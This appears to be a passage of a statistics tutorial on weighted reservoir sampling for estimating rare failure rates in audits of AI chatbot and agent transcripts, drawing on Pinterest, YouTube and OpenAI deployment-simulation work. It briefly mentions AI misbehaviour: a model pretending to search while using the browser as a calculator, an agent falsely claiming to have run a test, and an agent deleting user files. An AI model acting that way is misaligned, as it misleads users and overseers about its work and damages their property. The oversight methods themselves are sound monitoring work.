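| High-scored transcripts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cases of failure A | 200 | 1,800 |
| True rate | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Transcripts in the sample | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| Cases in the sample | 6 | 54 |
| Rate in the sample | 0.26% | 0.70% |

Health transcripts make up 10% of the stream but 23% of the sample, and their failure rate in the sample is less than half that of other transcripts. This happens because the classifier's false alarms fill the health part of the sample with harmless transcripts. An auditor who didn't correct for this might conclude that the model is unusually careful with medical questions.

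Comparisons between user groups go wrong in a similar way. A low-scored transcript is about 1/49 as likely to enter the sample as a high-scored one. If the classifier works well in English and badly in Vietnamese, most failures in Vietnamese conversations will score low, and the sample will contain hardly any of them.

The same problem can make a new model version look better than the old one. Suppose failure A occurs just as often in the new version but in different words, so that only 1,000 of the 2,000 cases score high instead of 1,800. If the total number of high scores stays the same, the number of these cases in the sample falls from 60 to 34. A plain count would show a 43% drop in failure A, although it is as common as before.

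### The reweighted estimate

Let y_i be 1 if transcript i contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the transcript's inclusion probability. The auditor wants the sum of y_i over the whole stream but can see y_i only for the sampled transcripts.

Suppose the auditor counts each sampled transcript a_i times. Transcript i then adds a_i × y_i to the estimate with probability p_i and nothing otherwise, so it adds p_i × a_i × y_i on average. For the average to be right whatever the failure is, p_i × a_i has to equal 1 for every transcript, so a_i must be 1/p_i. This gives the reweighted estimate:

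estimated total = sum of y_i/p_i over the sampled transcripts.

Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. In the running example, each high-scored transcript in the sample counts as about 30 transcripts and each low-scored one as about 1,480. On average, the sample holds 59.7 high-scored cases of failure A, which count as 1,800, and 0.135 low-scored cases, which count as 200.

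The estimate is unbiased because its average over all possible samples is the sum over the stream of p_i × y_i/p_i, which equals the sum of y_i. This holds even though transcripts compete for places in the reservoir, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. The risk score doesn't bias the estimate because it affects only p_i, which cancels.

This assumes that p_i is a fixed number, but in a weighted reservoir the auditor computes it from the threshold, which is random. *Sampling Sketches for Concave Sublinear Functions of Frequencies* (Cohen and Geri, 2019) proves that the estimate is still unbiased, using the argument already given for the threshold. Whatever the other keys are, a transcript with the failure still adds 1 to the estimate on average.

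A bad risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the score had nothing to do with failure A, so that only 20 of the 2,000 cases scored high, the average estimate would still be 2,000. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation by making a classifier progressively worse while leaving the true violations unchanged. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, and the interval containing 95% of the estimates became 63% wider.

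An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but any single estimate can be far off. For failure B, the sample contains no cases in about half of all months, which gives an estimate of 0. In another third of months it contains one case, which gives an estimate of about 1,480. Although the estimates average 1,000, no single month's estimate is close to that.

### Conditions for the proof

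The proof needs very little, but an audit can easily break its conditions.

- Every transcript that might contain the failure needs an inclusion probability above zero, as Cohen points out. If the auditor gives short conversations a weight of 0, the estimate covers only the longer ones.
- The auditor has to divide by the probability that the sampler really used. If a fault loses a third of the high-scored transcripts before they reach the reservoir, the estimate for that group comes out a third too low.
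- The random number U must not depend on the transcript. The weight can depend on anything known before the draw, including a hunch.
- Reviewers have to read every sampled transcript and label it correctly. (A later section deals with wrong labels.)

Unread transcripts are a common problem. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes how Google estimates the share of YouTube videos that break its rules, and notes that some reviews are usually missing when the estimate is due. Reviewers may start with the highest-scoring videos so that the platform can remove bad ones quickly, in which case most of the missing reviews are of low-scoring videos. Dividing by the number of videos reviewed doesn't correct for this imbalance.

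Liu recommends post-stratification, which estimates the failure rate separately for each range of scores and multiplies it by the known number of items in that range. In the running example, the estimated number of failures is 100,000 times the failure rate among the high-scored transcripts that reviewers have read, plus 9.9 million times the rate among the low-scored ones. This estimate is correct on average if the unread transcripts resemble the read ones with similar scores. They won't if failures take longer to confirm than harmless transcripts, in which case Liu advises waiting until few reviews are missing.

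### Shares and comparisons from one sample

To turn the estimated total into a share, the auditor can divide it by the number of transcripts in the stream, which the log records. Sometimes there is no such number. If a reviewer decides what each conversation is about, for example, nobody knows how many health conversations the stream contains. The auditor can then estimate the denominator from the same sample:

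estimated share = (sum of y_i/p_i) / (sum of 1/p_i),

with both sums over the sampled transcripts in the group. This is the ratio form, or Hájek estimate. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

For a rare failure across the whole stream, the two forms give nearly the same answer. In the running example, the sum of 1/p_i is typically within 1.2% of 10 million, and this error is negligible compared with the uncertainty about failure A. The ratio form is much more precise for common properties. If 90% of transcripts have a property, whatever their score, the plain estimate of its share has a standard deviation of about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the ratio form. If every transcript has the property, the ratio form gives exactly 100%, while the plain estimate can exceed it.

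At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues store each sampled item's views by country, content age and the part of the site where people saw it. They can then estimate and compare violation rates for any of these groups without drawing a new sample. An auditor of transcripts could do the same by storing the topic, language, country and model version with each transcript.

Reweighting removes the false difference between health and everything else, but it can't make up for a lack of cases. The corrected estimate for health averages 200 cases, with a standard deviation of about 190, so the sample could hardly show whether health conversations fail at half the usual rate or twice it.

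### Variance

A transcript with the failure has probability p_i of being sampled. It adds 1/p_i to the estimate if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is p_i × (1/p_i)² − 1, which equals (1 − p_i)/p_i. Transcripts that are less likely to be sampled therefore add more uncertainty to the estimate.

In most designs with a fixed sample size, the auditor also has to allow for covariances, because one transcript's place is another's loss. Cohen and Geri note that for a reservoir of this kind with at least two places, the covariances between the contributions are exactly zero. The variances therefore add up:

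variance of the estimated total = sum of (1 − p_i)/p_i over all transcripts with the failure.

Strictly, this should be averaged over the possible thresholds, but with 10,000 places the threshold hardly varies.

For failure A, each of the 1,800 high-scored cases adds about 29 to the variance and each of the 200 low-scored cases adds about 1,481. The total is about 349,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 590. Under uniform sampling, each case adds (n − m)/m, a formula that *Sampling to estimate arbitrary subset sums* also gives. This is 999 in the running example, so the standard deviation for all 2,000 cases is about 1,410, more than twice what it is with the weights.

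About 85% of the remaining variance comes from the 200 cases the classifier missed. Different weights would change this share, as the next section explains.

The auditor doesn't know which transcripts contain the failure, so the variance also has to be estimated from the sample. The same reweighting applies, so each sampled transcript that contains the failure adds (1 − p_i)/p_i² to the estimate. For a share in the ratio form, the auditor multiplies (1 − p_i)/p_i² by the square of y_i minus the estimated share, sums this over all the sampled transcripts in the group, and divides by the square of the estimated group size.

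Theoretical guarantees for weighted sampling can look better than this because they concern sums of weights, not numbers of cases. The transcripts with failure A carry 0.6% of the total weight in the stream. Cohen and Geri's bound on the standard deviation of an estimate of that weight is 13% of the true value, while the standard deviation of the estimated number of cases is 30% of the true number.

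### Effective sample size

Software for weighted samples often reports an effective sample size, using a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

(sum of 1/p_i)² / sum of (1/p_i)²,

with both sums over the sample. If all the probabilities are equal, this is the number of transcripts in the sample. In the running example it is about 6,800, so an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the weights had wasted nearly a third of the reviewers' time.

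Kish's formula measures how much unequal weights reduce an estimate's precision when the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated, but for failure A they are strongly related. An auditor can instead calculate, for each failure, how large a uniform sample would need to be to give an estimate with the same standard deviation.

| | Failure A | Failure B | 2,000 cases unrelated to the score |
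|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in a uniform sample | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cases in the weighted sample | 60 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Standard deviation, uniform | 1,410 | 1,000 | 1,410 |
| Standard deviation, weighted | 590 | 1,220 | 1,710 |
| Uniform sample with the same precision | 57,000 | 6,700 | 6,800 |

For failure A, the weighted reservoir estimates the rate as precisely as a uniform sample of 57,000 transcripts would. Kish's figure is right for a failure unrelated to the score, and nearly right for failure B. It is the same in all three cases because it is calculated from the weights alone, without the labels.

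For the same reason, Kish's effective sample size won't show an auditor that a classifier has stopped working. In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, it improved from 43% of the actual sample when the classifier worked well to 49% when the classifier worked worst, while the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations found alongside the effective sample size. An auditor should do the same, and separately record how many of those violations came from low-scored transcripts.

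### Confidence intervals when the sample holds few cases

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the estimate's standard deviation, as estimated from the sample. This works badly when there are few cases, because a sample that misses the most influential cases gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small.

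In about 87% of months, the reservoir holds no low-scored case of failure A. A typical sample from such a month has 60 high-scored cases, which gives an estimate of about 1,810. Its standard error is about 230, but the true standard deviation is 590. The interval runs from about 1,360 to 2,260, which includes the true total of 2,000, but it wouldn't with 52 or fewer high-scored cases. Over many months, these intervals would contain the true total about 85% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that missed it would be too low.

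For failure B, the interval is useless in about half of all months because the sample contains no cases. The estimate and the standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.

Liu found the same problem at YouTube. In a simulated example with 1,000 sampled items, the standard error was on average 40% too small whenever the sample contained no violation from the low-risk group. Weighted sampling makes such samples more likely because it takes fewer items from the low-risk group.

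Wilson's interval avoids a width of zero. The usual interval computes the standard error from the observed share, so its width is zero when that share is 0. Wilson's interval contains every possible true share within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from that possible true share. If reviewers read k transcripts and find no failure, the upper limit is 3.84/(k + 3.84).

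Suppose reviewers find 60 cases of failure A among the 3,320 high-scored transcripts and none among the 6,680 low-scored ones. The Wilson interval is about 1,410 to 2,320 cases for the high-scored part of the stream and 0 to about 5,700 for the low-scored part. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range of about 1,400 to 8,000 cases for the whole stream.

A uniform sample with two cases of failure A gave an interval from about 240 to 7,200. The weighted sample raises the lower limit almost sixfold but doesn't lower the upper limit. The upper limit depends mainly on how many low-scored transcripts reviewers have read without finding a failure, and the weighted sample contains fewer of these than the uniform one. The auditor can therefore be confident that failure A is not very rare, but has no better evidence than the uniform sample gave that it isn't common.

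Adding up the limits usually makes the range too wide, because errors in different groups partly cancel. In *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, Yan and Su propose a combined version, the stratified Wilson interval, in which the adjustment for each group depends on the width of the overall interval. Liu compared this interval with two alternatives in 4,000 simulated samples, drawn from data that had five risk groups and was built to resemble YouTube's.

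| Interval | Result in Liu's simulation |
|---|---|
| Usual interval | poor coverage until the sample reached about 100,000; misses mostly too low |
| Jeffreys interval, which in effect adds half a case to each group | too little coverage in small samples; misses mostly too high |
| Stratified Wilson interval | slightly more than 95% coverage; misses fairly balanced at about 25,000 items |

The stratified Wilson interval is a sensible default for an audit, because an interval that is somewhat too wide does less harm than one that ends below the true failure rate. Liu doesn't claim that any one interval is best for every problem. At YouTube, weighted sampling combined with post-stratification more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the intervals over 30% narrower.

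### Uniform traffic and difficult prompts in OpenAI's forecasts

AI developers have long tested new models on prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Such a test set is like a heavily weighted sample with unrecorded inclusion probabilities, so reweighting cannot recover the failure rate in normal use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare this approach with Deployment Simulation, which is based on uniform samples of real traffic, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

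1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Let a language model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, check a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare.

They applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Of the 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. The sampling frame excluded users who had not consented, Temporary Chats, staff, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, Codex and every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply to ordinary consumer chat and provide little evidence about business use or coding agents.

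The comparison was with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of its replies to the prompts in that category, compared with 0.063% in real traffic. Despite this gap, a developer might still hope that the set shows whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

The failure rate on difficult prompts often didn't change in the same direction as the real rate. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two releases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). For instance, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, replies that helped with violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000, while the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

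This is evidence that selected prompts can mislead, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. Three of those five were about extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the difficult prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong predictions. Without the ties, the methods were right in 9 and 7 of the remaining 10 cases. Nine of the 13 cases also came from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in retrospect.

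The methods also differed in more than how they selected prompts. The simulation used recent conversations, while the difficult prompts came from cases in which earlier models had failed. The simulation also used the same graders before and after release, whereas the results for the difficult prompts came from OpenAI's published system cards. A cleaner test would draw a uniform and a weighted sample from one pool of recent conversations, grade both the same way, and estimate the failure rate with and without reweighting.

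Assuming that every rate stays the same as for the previous model gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts did. Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that their simulation would beat this assumption, but it didn't. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). Among categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8 of 11. That comparison is biased towards the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked for having changed a lot. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

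The simulated environment was probably a larger source of error than the sample in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation. An unbiased sample doesn't help much if the model behaves differently when the auditor replays the conversation.

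The error also depended on which conversations the researchers sampled from. When they started from 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and reweighting can't add the kinds of use that have appeared since.

OpenAI could use uniform samples this large because language models read them, but the company says its approach can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose skewing the sample towards conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the bias.

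## Setting the weights from a risk score

The running example gives high-scored transcripts a weight of 50 and the rest a weight of 1. The reweighted estimate would still be unbiased if the ratio were 5 or 5,000, but the ratio affects its precision, and a larger ratio doesn't always make it more precise.

### The square-root rule

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate how often one failure occurs. Let g_i be the failure probability of transcript i, meaning the share of transcripts with the same risk score that contain the failure. The variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − p_i)/p_i over the transcripts with the failure. The auditor doesn't know in advance which ones those are, but transcript i is one of them with probability g_i, so on average it adds

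g_i × (1 − p_i)/p_i = g_i/p_i − g_i.

The weights don't affect the second term. The auditor therefore wants the sum of g_i/p_i to be as small as possible, while the inclusion probabilities add up to m, the number of places.

Moving a tiny amount d of inclusion probability from transcript j to transcript i lowers the term for i by d × g_i/p_i² and raises the term for j by d × g_j/p_j². The move helps if the fall is larger than the rise, and the opposite move helps if it is smaller. The best probabilities therefore make g/p² the same for every transcript, which means that p_i is proportional to the square root of g_i. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising under a constraint. Inclusion probabilities in a large stream are nearly proportional to the weights, so the weights should also be proportional to the square root of g_i.

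Failure A occurs in 1.8% of high-scored transcripts and 0.002% of low-scored ones. The first probability is 891 times the second, so the best weight ratio is the square root of 891, or about 30.

It may seem more natural to make the weights proportional to the failure probability itself, but this gains nothing. Let F be the expected number of failures and n the length of the stream. With proportional weights, p_i is m × g_i/F, so every transcript adds g_i/p_i = F/m whatever its score, and the sum is nF/m. Under uniform sampling, p_i is m/n and the sum is also nF/m. More generally, if the weights are g raised to a power a, the sum is

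(sum of g_i^a) × (sum of g_i^(1 − a)) / m,

which stays the same if a and 1 − a change places. Uniform sampling has a = 0 and proportional weights have a = 1. The square root is halfway between them, where the sum is smallest.

### Five weight ratios for failure A

The table applies five ratios to the running example, with 10,000 places each time.

| Weight ratio, high to low | Cases of A in the sample | Standard deviation | One low-scored case counts as | Variance due to the 200 low-scored cases |
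|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 2 | 1,410 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30 (square root) | 42 | 580 | 1,290 | 77% |
| 50 | 60 | 590 | 1,480 | 85% |
| 891 (proportional) | 161 | 1,400 | 9,500 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 176 | 3,100 | 48,500 | 99.8% |

The steepest weights find the most failures but give the worst estimate, because of the 200 cases that the classifier missed. At a ratio of 5,000, one of these cases enters the sample in about one month in 240, or once in 20 years. It then counts as 48,500 transcripts, and the estimate jumps to about 50,000. In all the other months the estimate is about 1,800, with a standard error of about 130 that makes it look very precise. The estimates average 2,000, but only over many decades.

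The auditor doesn't need the exact best ratio, because any ratio between 10 and 90 gives a standard deviation within about 11% of the minimum. The original choice of 50 was therefore fine. Steep weights are still better for an auditor who wants examples of failure A to show the developer and doesn't need to estimate a rate.

Liu notes that if the auditor uses post-stratification, the weights should instead be proportional to the square root of g × (1 − g), which is highest when g is 50%. A score range in which 90% of transcripts contain the failure gets the same weight as one in which 10% do, because the labels are equally predictable in both. For rare failures, 1 − g is close to 1, so this rule gives nearly the same weights as the previous one.

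### Weak signals

Many signals of failure are much weaker than the classifier in the running example. Sheahan's signal is a user's worsening mood, and conversations that show it are only about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules. The square-root rule therefore justifies weighting them only about 1.4 times as heavily as the rest.

Here, the best weights help most when about 41% of conversations show the signal, and even then they reduce the variance by only 3%, which is like adding 300 transcripts to a uniform sample of 10,000. Overconfidence in the signal can increase the variance by far more. If a tenth of conversations showed the signal and the auditor gave them a weight of 50, the standard deviation would be 2.2 times that of a uniform sample.

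The signal is more useful for searching, as Sheahan used it, than for estimating. In a search, a signal that doubles the yield halves the reading needed to find each violation.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If five independent signals each doubled the odds of a rare failure, a transcript with all five would be about 32 times as likely to contain it as a transcript with none, which justifies a weight ratio of 5.7. But real signals overlap. An annoyed user may also repeat the question and then leave, so multiplying the three effects would count the same annoyance three times. It is safer to fit one model to all the signals and check its output against labels.

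### Turning a score into a probability

The square-root rule requires a probability, but most risk scores aren't probabilities. Liu explains that developers often train classifiers for rare events on data with extra positive examples, so the scores reflect the mix in the training data. A classifier trained on equal numbers of failures and harmless transcripts may give a score of 0.5 to a transcript that has only the average 0.02% chance of containing failure A.

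*Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on testing image classifiers with few labels, notes that neural networks trained on rare categories tend to be badly calibrated, meaning their scores don't match how often the category occurs. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports that treating a model's own probabilities as true when choosing what to sample can lead to overconfidence, particularly when those probabilities are very high or very low.

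A language model's stated confidence has the same weakness. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label in three tasks, including finding misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to the model's doubt often gave wide confidence intervals, because texts on which the model was overconfident had almost no chance of being selected.

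An auditor can calibrate a score with labels from an earlier sample.

1. Divide the scores into a few ranges.
2. In each range, use the reweighted estimate to find the share of transcripts that contain the failure.
3. Use the square root of that share as the weight for the range.

The lowest range is the hardest to weight because it usually contains no labeled failures. Last month's sample in the running example probably held no low-scored case of failure A, so the range's estimated failure share and its weight would both be zero. The sampler would then never select a low-scored transcript again, and the auditor could never discover the mistake. A simple remedy is to count half a case instead of none. Half a case in 6,680 low-scored transcripts, against 60 cases in 3,320 high-scored ones, gives a weight ratio of about 16. The resulting standard deviation is within 4% of the lowest possible.

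Liu's alternative is to fit a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, that extends the pattern from high scores to low ones. This avoids zeros, but the curve may be wrong where there are no labels to check it.

Weighting by the score also improves the data for the next calibration. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reuses its daily sample to calibrate scores for product experiments. When the sampler weighted content only by how often people saw it, about 80% of the sample had scores below 0.1, and each 0.1-wide score range above 0.3 held only about 2%. Multiplying the weights by the score put at least 7% of the sample in every range. For rarer categories, Pinterest starts with many narrow ranges and merges neighbours until each contains enough labeled items and enough positives.

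The same score can mean different things in different kinds of traffic. Xu and colleagues warn that, at the same score, AI-generated images may be more common among art than among home decor. In the health example from the previous section, failure A occurs in 0.36% of high-scored health transcripts and 3.24% of other high-scored ones. For an overall estimate, the high-scored health transcripts should therefore get a third of the weight of the others. An auditor who mainly wants to know about health would need to give them more weight.

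Some transcripts have no score, perhaps because the classifier timed out or couldn't read the language. Giving them a weight of zero would remove them from the frame. Dobi and colleagues write that Pinterest gives unscored content the day's median score, which keeps new content in the frame. In the running example the median transcript scores low, so under that rule an unscored one would get a weight of 1. This is too low if a missing score is a warning sign, as when an agent gets stuck and its run becomes too long for the classifier. If failure A occurred in 0.2% of unscored transcripts, about a hundred times the low-scored rate, they should get a weight of 10. The auditor can estimate the failure rate in unscored transcripts by treating them as a separate range.

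### Pinterest's weights and results

At Pinterest, which measures violations as a share of views, Dobi and colleagues give each piece of content the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views that day and s is the risk score. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and the score affect the weight, and ε is a small floor. In production both exponents are 1. An auditor who counts every transcript once can leave out C.

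To set up sampling for a new policy, a team first decides the smallest weekly change it needs to detect and calculates the effective sample size this requires. It then runs the system for a few days with γ at 0 and at 1, and chooses the smallest γ that finds enough violations while keeping Kish's effective sample size above that minimum. Kish's figure doesn't measure the precision of an estimate for failure A, but setting a minimum prevents very steep weights. In the running example, Kish's effective sample size falls from about 7,800 at a ratio of 30 to about 1,060 at a ratio of 891 and about 210 at a ratio of 5,000.

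The published results come partly from production and partly from a simulation with 300,000 invented items, of which 0.5% are violations.

| Change | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0 to 1 | a year of production, three policy areas | share of violations in the sample 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high |
| γ from 0 to 1 | simulation | intervals 46% narrower |
| γ from 1 to 2 | simulation | intervals about 15% narrower still, but effective sample size only 8% of the sample |
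| γ from 1 to 4 | simulation | intervals 2.9 times as wide, although 20% of the sample are violations |
| Moderately worse score, γ = 1 | simulation | intervals 27% wider, no added bias |
| Much worse score, γ = 1 | simulation | intervals 63% wider, no added bias |

The production result shows that the score works, but not how much more precise the estimates became. Failure A shows that a sample can contain 80 times as many failures as a uniform sample without giving a better estimate. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential and publishes no comparison of interval widths from production, so the evidence that its estimates became more precise comes from the simulation.

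The square-root rule would suggest a γ of one half if the score were a probability, but the simulated score isn't one. Violations have an average score of 0.8 and other items 0.2, but violations are so rare that a score of 0.5 corresponds to a violation probability of only 0.5%. A score of 0.75 corresponds to 41%. At low scores, the square root of the true probability rises roughly as the score to the power 2.25, so the better simulated results with a γ of 2 than with 1 are consistent with the rule.

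The collapse at a γ of 4 has a different cause from the reversal with failure A. Dobi and colleagues attribute it to a few extreme correction factors and to the instability of the ratio estimate, which divides by a total number of views that is itself estimated from the sample. Harmless items with scores near zero rarely enter the sample, but when one does, it distorts the estimated total. The simulation's score distributions imply that dividing by the known total instead would have made the intervals at a γ of 4 less than half as wide as at 1. Even so, this would be a poor reason to use such steep weights on real traffic, because hardly any violations in the simulation score below 0.2, whereas a real classifier can miss some failures completely, as it does with a tenth of the cases of failure A.

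In the simulations with worse scores, the average score of a violation fell from 0.8 to 0.57 in the moderate case and to 0.5 in the severe one. This widened the intervals at a γ of 1, and steeper weights would have widened them further. If the classifier in the running example came to recognise only 1,000 of the 2,000 cases of failure A, the standard deviation at a ratio of 30 would double to about 1,150, which is still below the 1,410 of uniform sampling. At a ratio of 891, it would rise to about 3,080.

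Whenever Pinterest updates the model that produces the scores, it runs the estimate with both the old and the new version. The two estimates should agree within their statistical uncertainty. Dobi and colleagues report that the updates have modestly changed the width of the intervals but not the level of the estimates.

### The floor and the defensive mixture

Pinterest's ε keeps every weight above zero, which is enough to make the estimate unbiased. But the team sets ε below the lowest score it has observed, so ε does little to limit the correction factors. If a more detailed score gave some transcripts in the running example a weight of 0.001 instead of 1, one failure among them would add about 1.5 million to the estimate. To limit the correction factors, the floor has to be a reasonable fraction of the average weight.

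The statistician Tim Hesterberg worked out how to guarantee this. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposes mixing the chosen sampling scheme with the original, unweighted distribution. For a reservoir, this means replacing each weight w with

λ + (1 − λ) × w/(average weight),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The new weights average 1 and none is below λ. Each transcript therefore has at least about λ times its chance under uniform sampling, and its correction factor is at most about 1/λ times the uniform one. With a λ of 0.2, no transcript in the running example counts as more than about 5,000.

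The variance of the estimate is also at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, for any failure and any risk score. It is usually much lower than this bound.

| Original weight ratio | No mixing | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 577 | 581 |
| 5,000 | 3,100 | 960 |

The table gives standard deviations for failure A. Mixing barely raises the standard deviation when the weights are already good, and it removes most of the excess when they are much too steep. With a λ of 0.5, the standard deviation for the steep weights falls further, to about 650.

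Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the sampling scheme is doubtful or the sample will be used for several questions. Liu recommends the mixture for YouTube partly because people who upload forbidden videos learn to evade the classifiers, so low scores become less reliable over time. The average weight of a stream isn't known until the stream ends, but the auditor can use last month's average, which shifts the bound only a little.

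Li and colleagues use data to choose the amount of mixing. They label a small initial sample, use it to estimate where the model makes errors, and pick the mixture with the lowest predicted variance, allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. In tests on opinion surveys and census data, the method stayed close to uniform sampling when it had few labels and relied more on the model as labels accumulated. It was never noticeably worse than either extreme. Its formal guarantee holds only for large samples, and the researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how much error it allows for.

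Their preferred mixture is geometric, which in a reservoir means raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, much like lowering Pinterest's γ. This worked better than Hesterberg's kind of mixture in their survey data. But a weight close to zero stays close to zero, so the geometric mixture doesn't limit the correction factors. An auditor can use a power to make the weights efficient, then mix in a λ of 0.2 to limit those factors.

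### Weighting by severity

A count treats every failure alike, but an auditor may care more about an agent that deletes a user's files than about one that falsely claims to have run a test. Suppose the auditor assigns each failure a number of units of harm, h, and wants to estimate the total harm in the stream. A failure now adds h/p to the estimate instead of 1/p, so the quantity to minimise is the sum of g_i × h_i²/p_i. The same argument as before gives weights proportional to

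h × √g.

A transcript with ten times the severity should therefore get ten times the weight, while one with ten times the probability of harm should get only about 3.2 times the weight. As a result, two transcripts with the same expected harm can need different weights. For example, a 1% chance of 10 units of harm and a 10% chance of 1 unit both average 0.1 units, but the first transcript should get about 3.2 times the weight of the second. If the severity is uncertain, the weight should be the square root of the expected squared harm, a special case of the general rule that Li and colleagues use.

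Language models can supply severity ratings. Sheahan had them rate each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. GPT-5 came closer to human experts' ratings than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models did. The test set had a higher share of problem conversations than real traffic does, so the ratings may be less reliable on an ordinary stream.

The auditor should decide how much harm each rating stands for, because using the ratings directly as h would assume that one failure rated 6 is exactly as bad as two rated 3. The auditor should also publish that decision, since it affects both the sampling and the estimated total. A transcript rated 0 still needs a positive weight in case the rating is wrong.

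### One reservoir for several failures

Weights that suit one failure can be bad for another. Hesterberg gives an extreme example in which a scheme for sampling from a bell curve concentrates on the highest 1% of values. The scheme reduces the variance of the estimated share of such values 37-fold, but raises the variance of the estimated average 1,433-fold.

In the running example, the conflict is milder when the weights are moderate. For failure B, which occurs only in low-scored transcripts, the standard deviation is 1,000 under uniform sampling, about 1,130 at a ratio of 30, and about 7,000 at a ratio of 5,000.

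If the auditor knows roughly how common both failures are, the square-root rule can balance them. To minimise the sum of the two squared relative errors, the weight should be the square root of

g_A/F_A² + g_B/F_B²,

where F_A and F_B are the total numbers of cases. This gives a ratio of about 6.5. The standard deviation for failure A is then about 710, half that of a uniform sample, and for failure B it is about 1,030, only 3% worse than uniform. The calculation works only for failures that the auditor already knows about.

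With many classifiers, a simpler method is to calculate each transcript's inclusion probability in a separate sample for each type of failure, then use the largest of these probabilities. Cohen shows that every estimate is then at least as precise as it would be from a separate sample, because raising an inclusion probability never increases the variance. The combined sample is no larger than the separate samples put together, and is that large only if they share no transcripts.

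Audit samples for different failures can usually share many transcripts, because each sample needs some transcripts that its classifier scored low. Suppose ten classifiers look for ten different failures, each flags a different 100,000 transcripts, and each failure calls for a weight ratio of 30. Ten separate samples of 10,000 would take 100,000 places, but a combined sample needs only about 30,000. If the auditor has just 10,000 places, the combined sample measures each failure about as precisely as a separate sample of 3,300 would. For a failure as common as A, the standard deviation of the estimate would be about 1,000, which is still lower than with uniform sampling.

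Pinterest avoids the conflict by setting the weights and the number of labels separately for each policy. In three typical policy areas it labels 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 items a day, which is feasible because a language model does most of the labeling. An auditor who relies on six human reviewers has to use one sample for all the objectives. Cohen also proves that a combined sample keeps its guarantee for any linear combination of the objectives with non-negative coefficients. If each objective is the harm from one type of failure, an auditor who later decides that one type is twice as serious as first thought can recalculate the total without drawing a new sample.

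## Rare failures the sample is likely to miss

Liu estimates that an auditor needs roughly 100 cases of a failure to estimate how common it is to within 20%. One case is enough to show that the failure happens at all. Epidemiologists plan for these two aims separately. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance* (Cameron, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) measures a survey of disease prevalence by its precision and lack of bias, and a search for a first outbreak by the chance of finding it in time. An auditor looking for rare failures also needs to know the chance of finding them in time, which a standard deviation doesn't give.

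### The chance of finding at least one case

If K transcripts contain the failure and each has probability p of being in the sample, the chance that the sample holds none of them is about (1 − p)^K. For small p this is close to exp(−Kp), and Kp is the expected number of cases in the sample. The detection probability is therefore

1 − exp(−expected number found).

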